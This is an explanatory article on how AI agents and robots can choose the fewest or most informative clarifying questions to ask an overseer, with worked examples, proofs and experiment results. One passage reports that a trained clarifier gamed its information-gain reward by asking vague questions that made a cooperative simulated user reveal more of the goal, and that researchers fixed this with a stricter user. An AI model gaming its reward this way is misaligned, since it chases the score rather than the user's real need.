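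- In a simulation of feeding a patient, the robot learned where to hold the spoon using one model of robot arm and then had to apply this to another.
- In a test on text, it learned a person's taste in writing from comments in a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum.

The new method beat information gain about the parameters in all three, by up to 85%. However, the people were simulated, and about 95% of their answers matched their true preferences. The change of setting also favours a method that takes the second setting into account, so the advantage may be smaller for a system that asks and acts in the same setting.

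In the text test, the version designed to predict answers unexpectedly ranked better than the version designed for ranking. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because the questions were chosen greedily, each for its immediate benefit. Choosing questions this way doesn't guarantee the best sequence, even when they target the right unknown.

### Training language models on information gain

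Several systems from 2026 use information gain to train language models to ask questions. During training the researchers know what the simulated user wants, so they can measure the gain after each answer instead of predicting it. The gain is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the answer multiplies the probability of the correct candidate. If the overseer of the quarterly report wants fiscal quarters and net figures, a "yes" to "Fiscal quarters?" raises the probability of that candidate from 0.30 to 0.75, a gain of log<sub>2</sub> 2.5 = 1.32 bits. If the overseer wants calendar quarters, the "no" yields 0.74 bits. Weighting these gains by the probabilities of the two answers, 0.4 and 0.6, gives the expected information gain again, 0.97 bits.

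*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to customer-service agents. In its test, based on τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to change a simulated user's shop orders or flight bookings. After each tool call, a small second model, the clarifier, decides whether to ask the user a question. The reward for asking is the rise in the average log-probability that the model gives to each token in a description of the user's true goal, and the reward for not asking is zero.

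In one case, a user wants to exchange some shoes. When asked to confirm the exchange, the user only repeats the request, and the log-probability falls from −3.26 to −3.32, for a score of −0.05. When asked for the payment method, the user gives a gift card number, and the log-probability rises from −3.26 to −2.62, for a score of 0.65.

The researchers trained the clarifier on shop tasks only, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With five different agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. For one of the agents they also compared other ways of training the clarifier:

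| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the reply, ignoring the probability before | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user explains everything at the start | 18% | 0 |

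Asking badly was worse than not asking, and the clarifier trained on information gain asked the fewest questions of the four. The differences are small, since 3 percentage points on 50 airline tasks is one or two tasks. The rise in success for all five agents on both kinds of task is more convincing. No agent completed half the tasks in either domain, so it is hard to know how much a stronger agent would benefit.

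The clarifier also learned to exploit a cooperative simulated user by repeatedly asking vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add. The user responded by revealing the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter user who answers such questions with "No, that's all." Information gain depends on the reply as well as the question, so a vague question can score well if the user volunteers too much.

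It matters here too which unknown a question is meant to resolve. Deng and colleagues removed personality descriptions such as "shy" from the goal texts but kept names and postcodes. A question that recovers a postcode could therefore earn a reward even if the agent has no use for the postcode.

#### Measuring gain about the final answer

CIGAsk avoids that problem by measuring information gain about the correct final answer instead of the user's whole intention. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained it mainly on questions about financial tables. In a typical example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A model that asked "Could you provide more context?" got no new information and gave a wrong total of 131,028. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right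 figure, 73,260.

The training reward has three parts:

- The first is the quality of the final answer, measured by its overlap with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The second is information gain. A frozen copy of the model estimates the log-probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and again with the reply deleted, and the difference counts toward the reward.
- The third is a bonus for knowing when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

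Removing parts of the reward shows what each contributes. These results are for a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 questions:

| Training | Answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| All three, but the model in training scores its own gain | 0.607 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

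Information gain mostly improved the model's questions, while the bonus mostly taught it when to ask. The last row suggests that the scoring model should stay fixed, because otherwise the standard shifts during training. But Deng and colleagues let their clarifier score its own questions and saw steady improvement, so the need for a fixed scorer may depend on the rest of the design.

Asking about 26% of clear requests is a problem for a busy overseer, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. With the same training, Gemma-2-9B asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, which makes fewer than one in five of its questions unnecessary. Its answer quality was nearly as high,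 at 0.774.

CIGAsk also depends on good answers during training. When Li and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a much weaker model, answer quality fell to 0.677. In a check of eight cases, only one of the weaker model's replies matched what the user was supposed to want. The researchers did not test CIGAsk with real people.

#### Working without a known answer

Both methods need ground truth during training. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models instead. Five language models answer the same request, and the system groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If all five agree, the request is probably clear. The cut-off for asking is 0.45, and a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 (in natural logarithms), so one differing answer is enough to exceed it. A language model also judges whether the request is missing something,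 and another settles any conflict between the two signals.

To choose a question, the system drafts three, simulates a reply to each, and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. Yang and colleagues used the results to train a single model, so that users don't have to wait for these steps. When they trained a version on questions chosen without this comparison, the share of its questions that asked about the right missing detail fell from 55.17% to 43.05% on one test set, and by larger margins on two others.

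This entropy again measures uncertainty about the result, so two readings of a request that lead to the same answer add nothing to it. But answers can also differ because the models lack a fact, and then the overseer may not be able to help.

Rewarding a model only for information gain doesn't teach it to make a final guess. Hartmann and colleagues found that their twenty-questions model rarely guessed anything specific at first, so they began by rewarding only correct guesses reached in few questions and added information gain later. The skill carried over only weakly to a test of medical interviewing, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% with the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% with the larger one.

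### What the method needs

To score a list of questions, the system needs only its current belief about the candidates and, for each question, the chance of a "yes" under each candidate. For 20 candidates and 5 questions, those chances form a table of 100 numbers. The questions can come from any source and don't need to form a plan. The system updates its belief and rescores the list after each answer, so it can add new questions at any time.

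By contrast, exact planning has to consider every state of knowledge the system might reach. Zhang and colleagues count up to 3<sup>*n*</sup> such states for *n* relevant permissions, because the overseer may have granted, refused or not yet ruled on each one. With 14 permissions, that is nearly 4.8 million states.

Filling in the table can still take a lot of computation when a language model supplies the numbers, as BED-LLM showed. The computation is often worthwhile when the overseer's time is the main constraint, but less so if the overseer has to wait for the next question.

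Scoring questions one at a time can also miss the value of asking two. Suppose the system may merge two reports only if the overseer wants both in the same currency, and each is independently equally likely to be in euros or dollars. After an answer about one report, the chance of a match is still 50%. Each question alone therefore has zero gain, although the two answers together determine whether the system may merge the reports. A system that finds no useful single question should look two questions ahead before it stops searching.

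This example also shows why general guarantees are hard to get. Ellis and colleagues point out that greedy choice is provably close to the best plan if answers have diminishing returns, meaning that a question never becomes more valuable after others are answered. That condition fails here because the second question's value rises from 0 bits to 1 once the overseer has answered the first. Information gain also doesn't account for stakes, since a bit about a harmless choice counts as much as a bit about a dangerous one.

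## Choosing questions to minimise how many remain

Each question takes up the overseer's time, and entropy is only a proxy for how many questions remain. The system can also calculate that number directly and ask whichever question makes it smallest.

### The recursion

Let V be the expected remaining questions in a given state of knowledge, assuming that the system always asks the best question. If the system can already stop, V is zero. Otherwise

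V(now) = min over questions of [1 + P(yes) × V(after yes) + P(no) × V(after no)].

The 1 counts the question the system is about to ask. The other two terms average over the two states that may follow.

In the quarterly report example, the system starts with its guess, "Calendar quarters and gross?", because that takes the fewest questions on average. A "yes" ends the questioning and a "no" leaves an average of 1.5 more questions, so the expected total is 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.9. Starting with "Fiscal quarters?" takes an average of 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 2, and so does starting with "Net of returns?", even though its answer is the most uncertain.

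Although the formula defines V in terms of V, the system can compute it by starting with the states in which it can stop and working backwards, because every useful answer leaves fewer possibilities. This method is called dynamic programming. The table below shows the results for the permissions example, where the overseer would grant permissions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. It leaves out states that differ from a listed one only by swapping permissions 2 and 3, which are interchangeable.

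| What the robot knows | Best next question | Expected remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| No to 1 | none, no route exists | 0 |
| No to 2 and 3 | none, no route exists | 0 |
| Yes to 1 and 2 | none, route A is allowed | 0 |
| Yes to 1, no to 2 | 3 | 1 |
| No to 2, yes to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No to 2 | 3 | 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.1 |
| Yes to 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
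| Nothing | 2 or 3 | 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 2.09 |

Starting with permission 1 would take 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 questions on average. Starting with permission 4, which lies on neither route, would take 1 + 2.09 = 3.09, because the robot would still need an average of 2.09 questions after the answer. The recursion therefore rules out irrelevant questions without a separate search for them, although including them makes the table longer.

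Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, give a short proof that no plan can beat the result. Any plan starts with a question, which adds 1 to the count. After the answer, the rest of the plan can't do better than the best plan for the state it has reached. So the whole plan needs, on average, at least as many questions as the formula's minimum, and a system that always picks the minimising question achieves that minimum. Their proof treats all candidates as equally likely, but the argument also holds for unequal probabilities.

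### Why exact planning soon becomes too large

Different sequences of questions often lead to the same state. For example, the robot can hear "no" to permission 2 and then to permission 3, or the other way round. A program can therefore calculate V once for each state and store it for reuse. With 14 relevant permissions, it has to work through 4.8 million states instead of about 87 billion orders of asking, but with 20 there are about 3.5 billion states.

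The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of candidates. If the system may ask about any grouping of 20 candidates, it has to compare about 1.7 billion combinations of a remaining set and a way to split it. Dutta and colleagues kept the problem manageable by allowing only questions about listed attributes. They computed exact plans for tables of 25 and 100 places, cars and animals, and used them to grade seven language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models made steady progress but asked more questions than the exact plans needed. For much larger tables, Dutta and colleagues expect that the plans used for grading will have to be approximate.

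A few special cases need no table. Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover*, describe the general problem of working out whether a condition holds when each fact takes effort to check. If a task has one route that needs several independent permissions, the best order starts with the one the overseer is most likely to refuse. If the probabilities of a "yes" are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, asking in order from lowest to highest takes 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.48 questions on average, while the reverse order takes 2.44. If any one of several permissions would be enough, the best order starts with the one the overseer is most likely to grant. Permission 1 in the example belongs to two routes, so neither rule covers the whole problem.

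Otherwise, the system can look one or two questions ahead and use an estimate in place of V. The simplest version is choosing by expected information gain, which looks one question ahead and uses the remaining entropy as the estimate. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues point out that this estimate is exact if the system may ask any yes/no question and every probability is a power of one half, as with the sixteen candidates at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For other probabilities, the entropy is slightly too low, by amounts that differ between states, which can make the system choose the wrong question.

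### When the system may ask any yes/no question

Suppose the overseer hasn't said what format a report should be in. The system has a record of 39 earlier reports: 15 were PDFs, 7 spreadsheets, 6 slide decks, 6 web pages and 5 plain text. It uses these shares as the probabilities that the overseer wants each format, and it may ask whether the format is in any group it chooses.

"PDF or plain text?" splits the belief 20 to 19, which is as even as possible. If the answer is "yes", one more question settles the matter. If it is "no", the system asks about spreadsheets and then, if necessary, slides. The other two first questions in the table split the belief less evenly. Each average assumes that the system asks the best follow-up questions.

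| First question | Split | Answer uncertainty | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF or plain text? | 20 to 19 | 1.00 bits | 90/39 = 2.31 |
| PDF or spreadsheet? | 22 to 17 | 0.99 bits | 89/39 = 2.28 |
| PDF? | 15 to 24 | 0.96 bits | 87/39 = 2.23 |

The ranking by answer uncertainty is exactly backwards. To see why, think of each answer as having room for 1 bit. Szewczyk (2026), in *A Gallager-Type Redundancy Bound for Binary Fano Coding*, expresses a plan's excess over the entropy as a sum with one term per question:

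excess = Σ P(the system asks the question) × (1 − its answer uncertainty).

The question "PDF or plain text?" wastes almost nothing. But after a "yes", the system needs another whole question to choose between formats with weights of 15 and 5, which resolves only 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Asking only about PDF wastes 0.04 bits on the first question, but a "no" leaves four formats with weights of 7, 6, 6 and 5. These weights are so nearly equal that two more questions identify the format with hardly any waste. Over the whole plan, the waste is 0.12 bits with the even split and 0.045 bits with the PDF question.

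Huffman's algorithm finds the better plan. It joins plain text and web pages (5 + 6 = 11), then slides and spreadsheets (6 + 7 = 13), then those two pairs (11 + 13 = 24), and finally adds PDFs (24 + 15 = 39). Read from the top, the tree gives this plan:

```
PDF?
├─ yes: PDF                           1 question
└─ no:  Slides or spreadsheet?
        ├─ yes: Slides?
        │       ├─ yes: slides        3 questions
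        │       └─ no:  spreadsheet   3 questions
        └─ no:  Web page?
                ├─ yes: web page      3 questions
                └─ no:  plain text    3 questions
```

The joined totals also give the average: (11 + 13 + 24 + 39)/39 = 87/39.

This is optimal because a plan can always put its two least likely candidates at the bottom, under the same final question. If a likelier candidate took more questions than a less likely one, swapping them would lower the average. So joining the two least likely candidates doesn't raise the average, and the same argument applies to the shorter list that remains.

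The average number of questions in Huffman's plan must lie between the entropy and one more than it. Here the entropy is 2.19 bits and the average is 2.23. No plan can go below the entropy, because no answer carries more than 1 bit. The upper limit comes from a plan that gives each candidate −log<sub>2</sub> *p* questions, rounded up. Such a plan always exists, and the rounding adds less than one question to each candidate. In this example, PDFs would take 2 questions and everything else 3, for an average of 2.62. Huffman's plan never has a higher average than this plan. It comes close to the upper limit when one candidate is almost certain. For example, a 99/1 choice has an entropy of 0.08 bits but still takes one question.

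The weakness of Huffman's algorithm is that it may require many different questions. Dagan and colleagues show that a repertoire of questions that allows the best plan for every possible set of probabilities has to grow roughly as 1.25<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* candidates. Their simpler plans use only two kinds of question, chosen by a short rule. If the most likely candidate has a probability above 0.3, the system asks about it alone. Otherwise, it keeps the candidates in a fixed order and splits the list where the total probabilities of the two parts are closest to equal. In the report-format example, PDFs have a probability of 0.38, so the system asks about them first. If the answer is no, the most likely remaining format has a probability of 7/24, or about 0.29, so the system splits the list between slides and web pages. This plan takes an average of 2.23 questions, the same as Huffman's.

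If the overseer must explicitly confirm the final choice, Huffman's tree may no longer be best. Adding the missing confirmations to the plan above raises its average to 2.54 questions, while guessing one format at a time, starting with the most likely, averages 2.46. Gill and Wu prove that the best plan with explicit confirmation still averages less than one question above the entropy.

Huffman's algorithm also loses its guarantee when the system may ask only certain questions. *Constrained Optimal Querying* (2022) covers this problem in general, including the game Battleship. In the quarterly report example, a system that may ask only about quarters or returns, one at a time, needs 2 questions rather than Huffman's 1.9. The permissions example departs further from Huffman's conditions because the robot can also stop before it knows which candidate is true.

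### Proving that a route exists, or that none does

Zhang and colleagues first show how a plausible shortcut goes wrong. The robot finds the route most likely to be allowed and asks about whichever of its permissions the overseer is most likely to grant. Suppose the probabilities for permissions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Each route then has a 0.3 chance of being allowed, and the robot starts with permission 2:

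- After a "yes" (0.6), it asks about permission 1, and either answer ends the questioning.
- After a "no" (0.4), it turns to route B and asks about permission 3. If the answer is "yes", it still has to ask about permission 1.

The shortcut takes 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.6) = 2.24 questions on average. The best plan starts with permission 1. Half the time the overseer refuses it and the questioning ends. Otherwise the robot asks about permission 2 and, after a "no", about permission 3. This plan takes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average. With the shortcut, the robot looks only for a route that works, so it misses the chance to rule out both routes with one answer.

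To take both outcomes into account, Zhang and colleagues treat them as two covering problems. The robot keeps two lists:

| List | In the example | A set is covered by | If every set is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, as sets of the permissions they need | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | a refusal | no allowed route exists |
| Blocking sets | {1} and {2, 3} | a grant | an allowed route exists |

A blocking set is a group of permissions whose refusal would leave the robot with no route, even if the overseer granted every other permission. The set contains no unnecessary permissions, so granting any one of them along with everything outside the set would open a route. The robot has an allowed route once the overseer has granted at least one permission from every blocking set.

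The idea comes from linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under a list of constraints. When the constraints contradict each other, engineers look for small groups that cannot all hold and consider which constraints to drop. But the robot can't drop a constraint on its own authority. It can only choose which one to ask the overseer about, and the answer determines which list gets shorter.

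Each answer changes both lists. If the overseer refuses permission 2, route A is covered and drops out. Permission 2 can no longer help to cover a blocking set, so {2, 3} shrinks to {3}. If the overseer grants permission 2, {2, 3} is covered and drops out, and {1, 2} shrinks to {1}. The robot can stop when either list is empty, so it doesn't have to solve the full planning problem twice after every answer, once with all unanswered permissions counted as refused and once with them all counted as granted.

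Zhang and colleagues' formula for finding blocking sets is slightly too narrow, because it accepts only sets that share exactly one permission with every route. Suppose three routes need permissions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 respectively. Refusing any two permissions closes all three routes, but no set shares exactly one permission with each of them. The formula therefore gives an empty list, which the robot would take as proof that a route exists. It would not discover the mistake until it tried to compute the route. A correct list includes every set that shares at least one permission with every route and would no longer do so if any permission were removed from it.

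### Two rules for choosing the next permission

The set-cover rule scores a permission by the progress its answer should bring on both lists:

score = P(grant) × share of blocking sets it would cover + P(refusal) × share of routes it would cover.

When the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, permission 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Permissions 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot starts with permission 1 and follows the best plan, which averages 1.7 questions.

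With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the rule picks the wrong first question. Permission 1 scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/2 = 0.55 and permissions 2 and 3 again score 0.5, so the robot starts with permission 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average instead of 2.09. The rule always starts with permission 1 in this task, because permissions 2 and 3 initially score 0.5 whatever their probabilities, and permission 1 always scores more. If permissions 2 and 3 each have a probability of 0.1, the recursion shows that starting with permission 1 is right only when its probability is below about 0.57.

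The trouble is that the set-cover rule values progress on a list even if the robot is unlikely to finish it. A "yes" to permission 1 covers half the blocking sets, but the remaining one, {2, 3}, will probably never be covered. The inverse-coverage-ratio rule corrects for this by estimating how many questions remain. For any state, let *B* be the number of blocking sets still to cover and *b* the largest number that a single question is expected to cover. Let *R* and *r* be the same quantities for routes. Then

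estimate = P(a route exists) × *B*/*b* + P(no route exists) × *R*/*r*.

If a route exists, the robot has to cover all *B* blocking sets before it can stop. One question covers at most *b* of them on average, and later questions do no better, so the robot needs at least P(a route exists) × *B*/*b* questions on average. The same reasoning applies to the routes, so each half of the formula is a lower limit on the expected number of remaining questions. Their sum is only an estimate and can be too high.

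The robot works out the estimate for both possible answers to each question, averages them, and asks the question with the lowest average. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the table compares the estimates with the exact values from the recursion:

| After the answer | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to 1 | 0.19 × 1/0.1 + 0.81 × 2/0.9 = 3.70 | 1.9 |
| No to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes to 2 | 0.9 × 1/0.9 + 0.1 × 2/0.9 = 1.22 | 1 |
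| No to 2 | 0.09 × 2/0.9 + 0.91 × 1/0.9 = 1.21 | 1.1 |

Asking about permission 1 leaves an estimated 0.9 × 3.70 = 3.33 questions, and asking about permission 2 leaves an estimated 0.1 × 1.22 + 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.21. The robot therefore asks about permission 2 first, then about permission 3 if the answer is "no". It averages 2.09 questions, which is the best possible. One of the estimates is almost twice the exact value, but the rule only has to rank the questions correctly.

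It also finds the best plan with the other set of probabilities, where it estimates 1.10 remaining questions after permission 1 and 2.16 after permission 2. This takes extra computation, because the robot has to work out the chance that a route exists after every possible answer. Zhang and colleagues calculate that chance by going through all combinations of grants and refusals for the open permissions.

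### What adaptive submodularity guarantees

Both rules are greedy, so they may fall short of the best plan. To find out by how much, Zhang and colleagues use Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). Adaptive submodularity is a form of diminishing returns that keeps greedy choice close to the best plan. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of covered blocking sets and the number of covered routes both have this property. Once a set is covered, no other permission can add it to the count again, so a permission's expected contribution can only stay the same or fall.

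For a single covering problem with independent items, always asking the question expected to cover the most sets takes at most 1 + ln *Q* times as many questions as the best plan, where *Q* is the number of sets to cover. But the robot has two covering problems and doesn't know which one it will be able to complete. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that the set-cover rule is near-optimal when the probabilities are all close to 0 or all close to 1, and they leave a general bound to future work.

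Even the single-list guarantee fits this task poorly. It requires that every possible set of answers completes the cover, which is true for the blocking sets only if a route certainly exists. But if a route certainly exists, the answers depend on each other, and an overseer who refuses permission 2 will grant permission 3. With the second set of probabilities, that refusal raises the expected benefit of asking about permission 3 from 0.53 of a blocking set to 1, which violates adaptive submodularity.

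Deshpande and colleagues had already found a way around this by combining the two lists into one score. With *k* blocking sets and *d* routes, the score is

*kd* − (blocking sets still to cover) × (routes still to cover).

The score reaches its maximum, *kd*, as soon as either list is fully covered. This always happens eventually, so the guarantee applies. A robot that always asks the question expected to raise the score most needs at most 1 + ln(*kd*) times as many questions as the best plan. The original proof behind this bound was flawed, but later work proved the bound for independent items.

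In the permissions example, *k* and *d* are both 2, so the limit is 1 + ln 4 = 2.39 times the best plan. For the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, that allows up to 5 questions, which is no help because only three permissions matter. The combined score also leads the robot to ask the wrong question first. Asking about permission 1 raises the score by an expected 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, compared with 2 for permission 2, so the robot starts with permission 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. The inverse-coverage-ratio rule has no such guarantee, but it finds the best plan here.

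The guarantee weakens quickly as problems get larger. Suppose there are ten routes, each with two permissions of its own. A blocking set must contain one permission from every route, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 blocking sets. The limit then rises to 1 + ln 10,240, or about 10 times the best plan. Deshpande and colleagues prove that such growth also occurs with every other score of this kind.

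Links between the permissions weaken the theory further. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a problem with four items, three of which have overlapping causes. *Q* is 1, so greedy choice would be optimal if the bound for independent items applied. It does at least 15% worse than the best plan because it starts with the item that overlaps with both of the others. A computer search found a case where it does 30% worse. A bound four times as large, 4 × (1 + ln *Q*), does hold for linked items.

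### Tests in a simulated building

The two rules have little theoretical support, so the case for them rests mainly on experiments. Zhang and colleagues simulated a robot on a 6 × 6 grid with five randomly placed walls. The robot started in the bottom-left corner and had to turn off a switch in the top-right corner. Crossing a carpet dirtied it, and the robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty, so it needed separate permission for each one.

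The first experiment used 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 random layouts for each number. The researchers drew the probability of each permission at random between 0 and 1. They compared the two rules with the exact plan and with several simpler methods, including the shortcut that pursues the most likely route. Both rules came close to the exact plan and asked fewer questions than the simpler methods. The inverse-coverage-ratio rule was slightly closer and took only a little more computing time. With 14 carpets, the exact plan took about 41 seconds per question.

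Tasks in this experiment averaged only about 1.5 to 3 questions, so a better rule saved at most about one question per task. That may still matter to an overseer who handles many tasks, though they wouldn't notice it in any single task.

The second experiment kept the number of carpets at 14 and varied how permissive the overseer was. The probabilities were drawn from 0 to 0.5, then from 0.1 to 0.6, and so on. Both rules stayed close to the exact plan in every range. The blocking-set half of the set-cover score worked well on its own when the overseer was likely to say yes, as did the route half when the overseer was likely to say no. A designer who knows that an overseer nearly always agrees could therefore use only the blocking-set half.

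Another simple method asked about the permission whose answer would do most to make one outcome likely, either a route after a "yes" or no route after a "no". It nearly matched the set-cover rule in the first experiment but did much worse for some ranges of probabilities in the second. This weakness was hidden in the first experiment because the results were averaged over all kinds of overseer.

The largest test used a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls. The exact plan was infeasible to compute, so the researchers compared the rules with an oracle that knew every answer in advance and asked only the questions needed to prove the outcome. The inverse-coverage-ratio rule again came closest to the oracle. But no real plan could match the oracle. In the permissions example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, an oracle would ask 1.9 questions on average, compared with 2.09 for the best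 plan. The remaining gap in the large grid therefore doesn't measure how many questions a better rule could save.

### What the rules assume

Both rules depend on the overseer answering correctly, as the simulated overseer always did, because each answer permanently removes sets from the lists. A mistaken "no" to permission 1 would end the permissions task at once, even if the overseer would have accepted either route. A mistaken "yes" could send the robot across a carpet that the overseer wanted kept clean.

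Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the probability of each permission and that the permissions are independent. Suppose instead that permissions 2 and 3 both concern carpets and the overseer always gives the same answer for both, with a 0.1 chance of a "yes". A robot that knows this can stop after one refusal and needs only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 questions on average. A robot that assumes independence goes on to ask about the other carpet and always needs 2. The recursion can account for such correlations because it needs only the probability of each answer in each state. The two rules would need new formulas for their probabilities, and the values would have to come from the overseer's past answers.

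## Which method asks fewer questions

If the probabilities are right and every answer is correct, a system that plans ahead to minimise the expected number of remaining questions asks no more questions on average than one that picks the most informative question each time. In practice, the choice between them depends on how many questions the planning saves and whether the system can finish the computation while somebody is waiting.

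### What the theory guarantees

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the system has to choose from a fixed list of questions, even if all candidates are equally likely. No known method solves such problems in a manageable time as the list grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the fixed list, because Huffman's algorithm finds the best plan almost instantly when the system may ask about any grouping of candidates.

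The problem gets even harder if the system has to plan its actions as well as its questions. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* that planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard in general, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. They look only one step ahead for that reason.

Greedy choice, which always takes the most even split, is quick. Dasgupta showed in 2004 that it needs, on average, at most 4 ln(1/*p*) times as many questions as the best plan, where *p* is the probability of the least likely candidate. Golovin and Krause published a smaller factor, 1 + ln(1/*p*), in 2011, but it relied on the same flawed proof as their bound for covering problems.

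Neither figure is very useful for a list of ordinary length. With 100 equally likely candidates, Dasgupta's factor is 18.4 and the best plan needs at least 6.64 questions, so the guarantee allows about 122. But any system that avoids useless questions finishes within 99, because each answer rules out at least one candidate. The smaller factor would allow about 37.

In small problems, the actual loss is usually far below these limits. With the five report formats, the even split added 0.08 of a question. In the permissions example, greedy choice finds the best plan for both sets of probabilities used so far, provided the robot measures its gain about whether an allowed route exists. Greedy choice does go wrong for a narrow range of probabilities. If permissions 2 and 3 each have a probability of 0.1, the best plan starts with permission 1 until that permission's probability reaches about 0.57,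 but greedy choice switches to permission 2 at about 0.52. Between those values, it wastes at most 0.1 of a question.

### A case where greedy choice does badly

Larger losses occur only when the list of possible questions has an unlucky structure. Suppose the overseer's report has seven sections, four for European offices, two for Asian offices and one for the American office. Each section contains a table and a chart, which makes 14 items. The system has to find out whether it can reuse last quarter's layout. There is an 86% chance that no item needs changing, and each item has a 1% chance of being the only one that does. The system stops asking once the overseer answers "yes" and opens the report to make the change, or once the answers have ruled out all 14 items.

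The system has five questions to choose from. The table shows how many uncleared items each one covers as greedy choice proceeds:

| Does anything need changing in... | At the start | After "no" on Europe | After "no" on Asia too |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tables? | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| the charts? | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| the European sections? | **8** | 0 | 0 |
| the Asian sections? | 4 | **4** | 0 |
| the American section? | 2 | 2 | **2** |

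Every possible question is unlikely to get a "yes", so the question that covers the most items has the most uncertain answer. Greedy choice therefore starts with the question about Europe, which has 0.40 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.37 for the question about the tables. After a "no", it asks the Asian question, which covers one more item than either the tables or the charts. After another "no", it asks the American question for the same reason. Adding the probabilities that each question is asked gives an average of 1 + 0.92 + 0.88 = 2.80 questions. Asking about the tables and then the charts takes an average of 1 + 0.93 = 1.93.

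The question about tables is valuable because the question about charts completes it, but the score rates each question alone. Each regional question therefore wins by one item, even though it leaves some tables and some charts to check. The gap widens as the report grows. With 511 sections in the same pattern, each region about half as large as the one before, greedy choice would take nine questions when nothing needs changing, and the best plan would still take two. Each doubling of the report adds one question to the greedy total, which is the logarithmic growth that the guarantees allow. Dasgupta also constructed cases with equally likely candidates in which the loss grows almost as fast as the logarithm.

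There are two easy remedies. Looking two questions ahead is enough here, since the questions about tables and charts together clear all 14 items, while those about Europe and Asia clear only 12. The system could also add a question that settles all 14 items with one answer, such as "Can I reuse the layout as it is?", though the overseer has to think about every item to answer it.

### Language models against an exact planner

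Dutta and colleagues ran the most direct test of planning, comparing seven language models with exact plans on tables of 25 and 100 places, cars or animals. To find a hidden item, the model asked about one listed attribute at a time, and a program looked up the answer and removed the items that didn't match. The game stopped when one item was left or when the remaining items had identical attributes. The models had no tools and started a fresh session for each hidden item.

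The study defines the planning gap as the average number of questions a model asks beyond what the exact planner needs for the same item. It reports results as curves of falling entropy and doesn't give average question counts for the planner, the models or greedy choice. It therefore shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is in questions.

When all candidates are equally likely and any question is allowed, splitting the list as evenly as possible is the best plan. It takes an average of 4.72 questions for 25 candidates and 6.72 for 100. Any advantage the planner has over greedy choice in these games must therefore come from the limited list of attributes. In the paper's sample game, the model first asks whether the place is on the coast, and a "no" leaves 9 of the 25 places. This uneven split still provides 0.94 bits of expected information, so a sensible first question from the list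 loses little.

A second set of games used abstract items with eight attributes, such as colour and shape, and up to five values for each. With 100, 200 and 300 items, the models again did worse than the planner.

The comparison probably makes the models look worse at planning than they are. The prompt printed in the paper names the attributes but omits the table, which the planner has in full. A model may correctly favor an even split but misjudge how many of the hundred animals in the table can swim. Dutta and colleagues also point out that real products can store the candidates and filter them exactly. Such a system can calculate which question to ask without relying on the model's memory.

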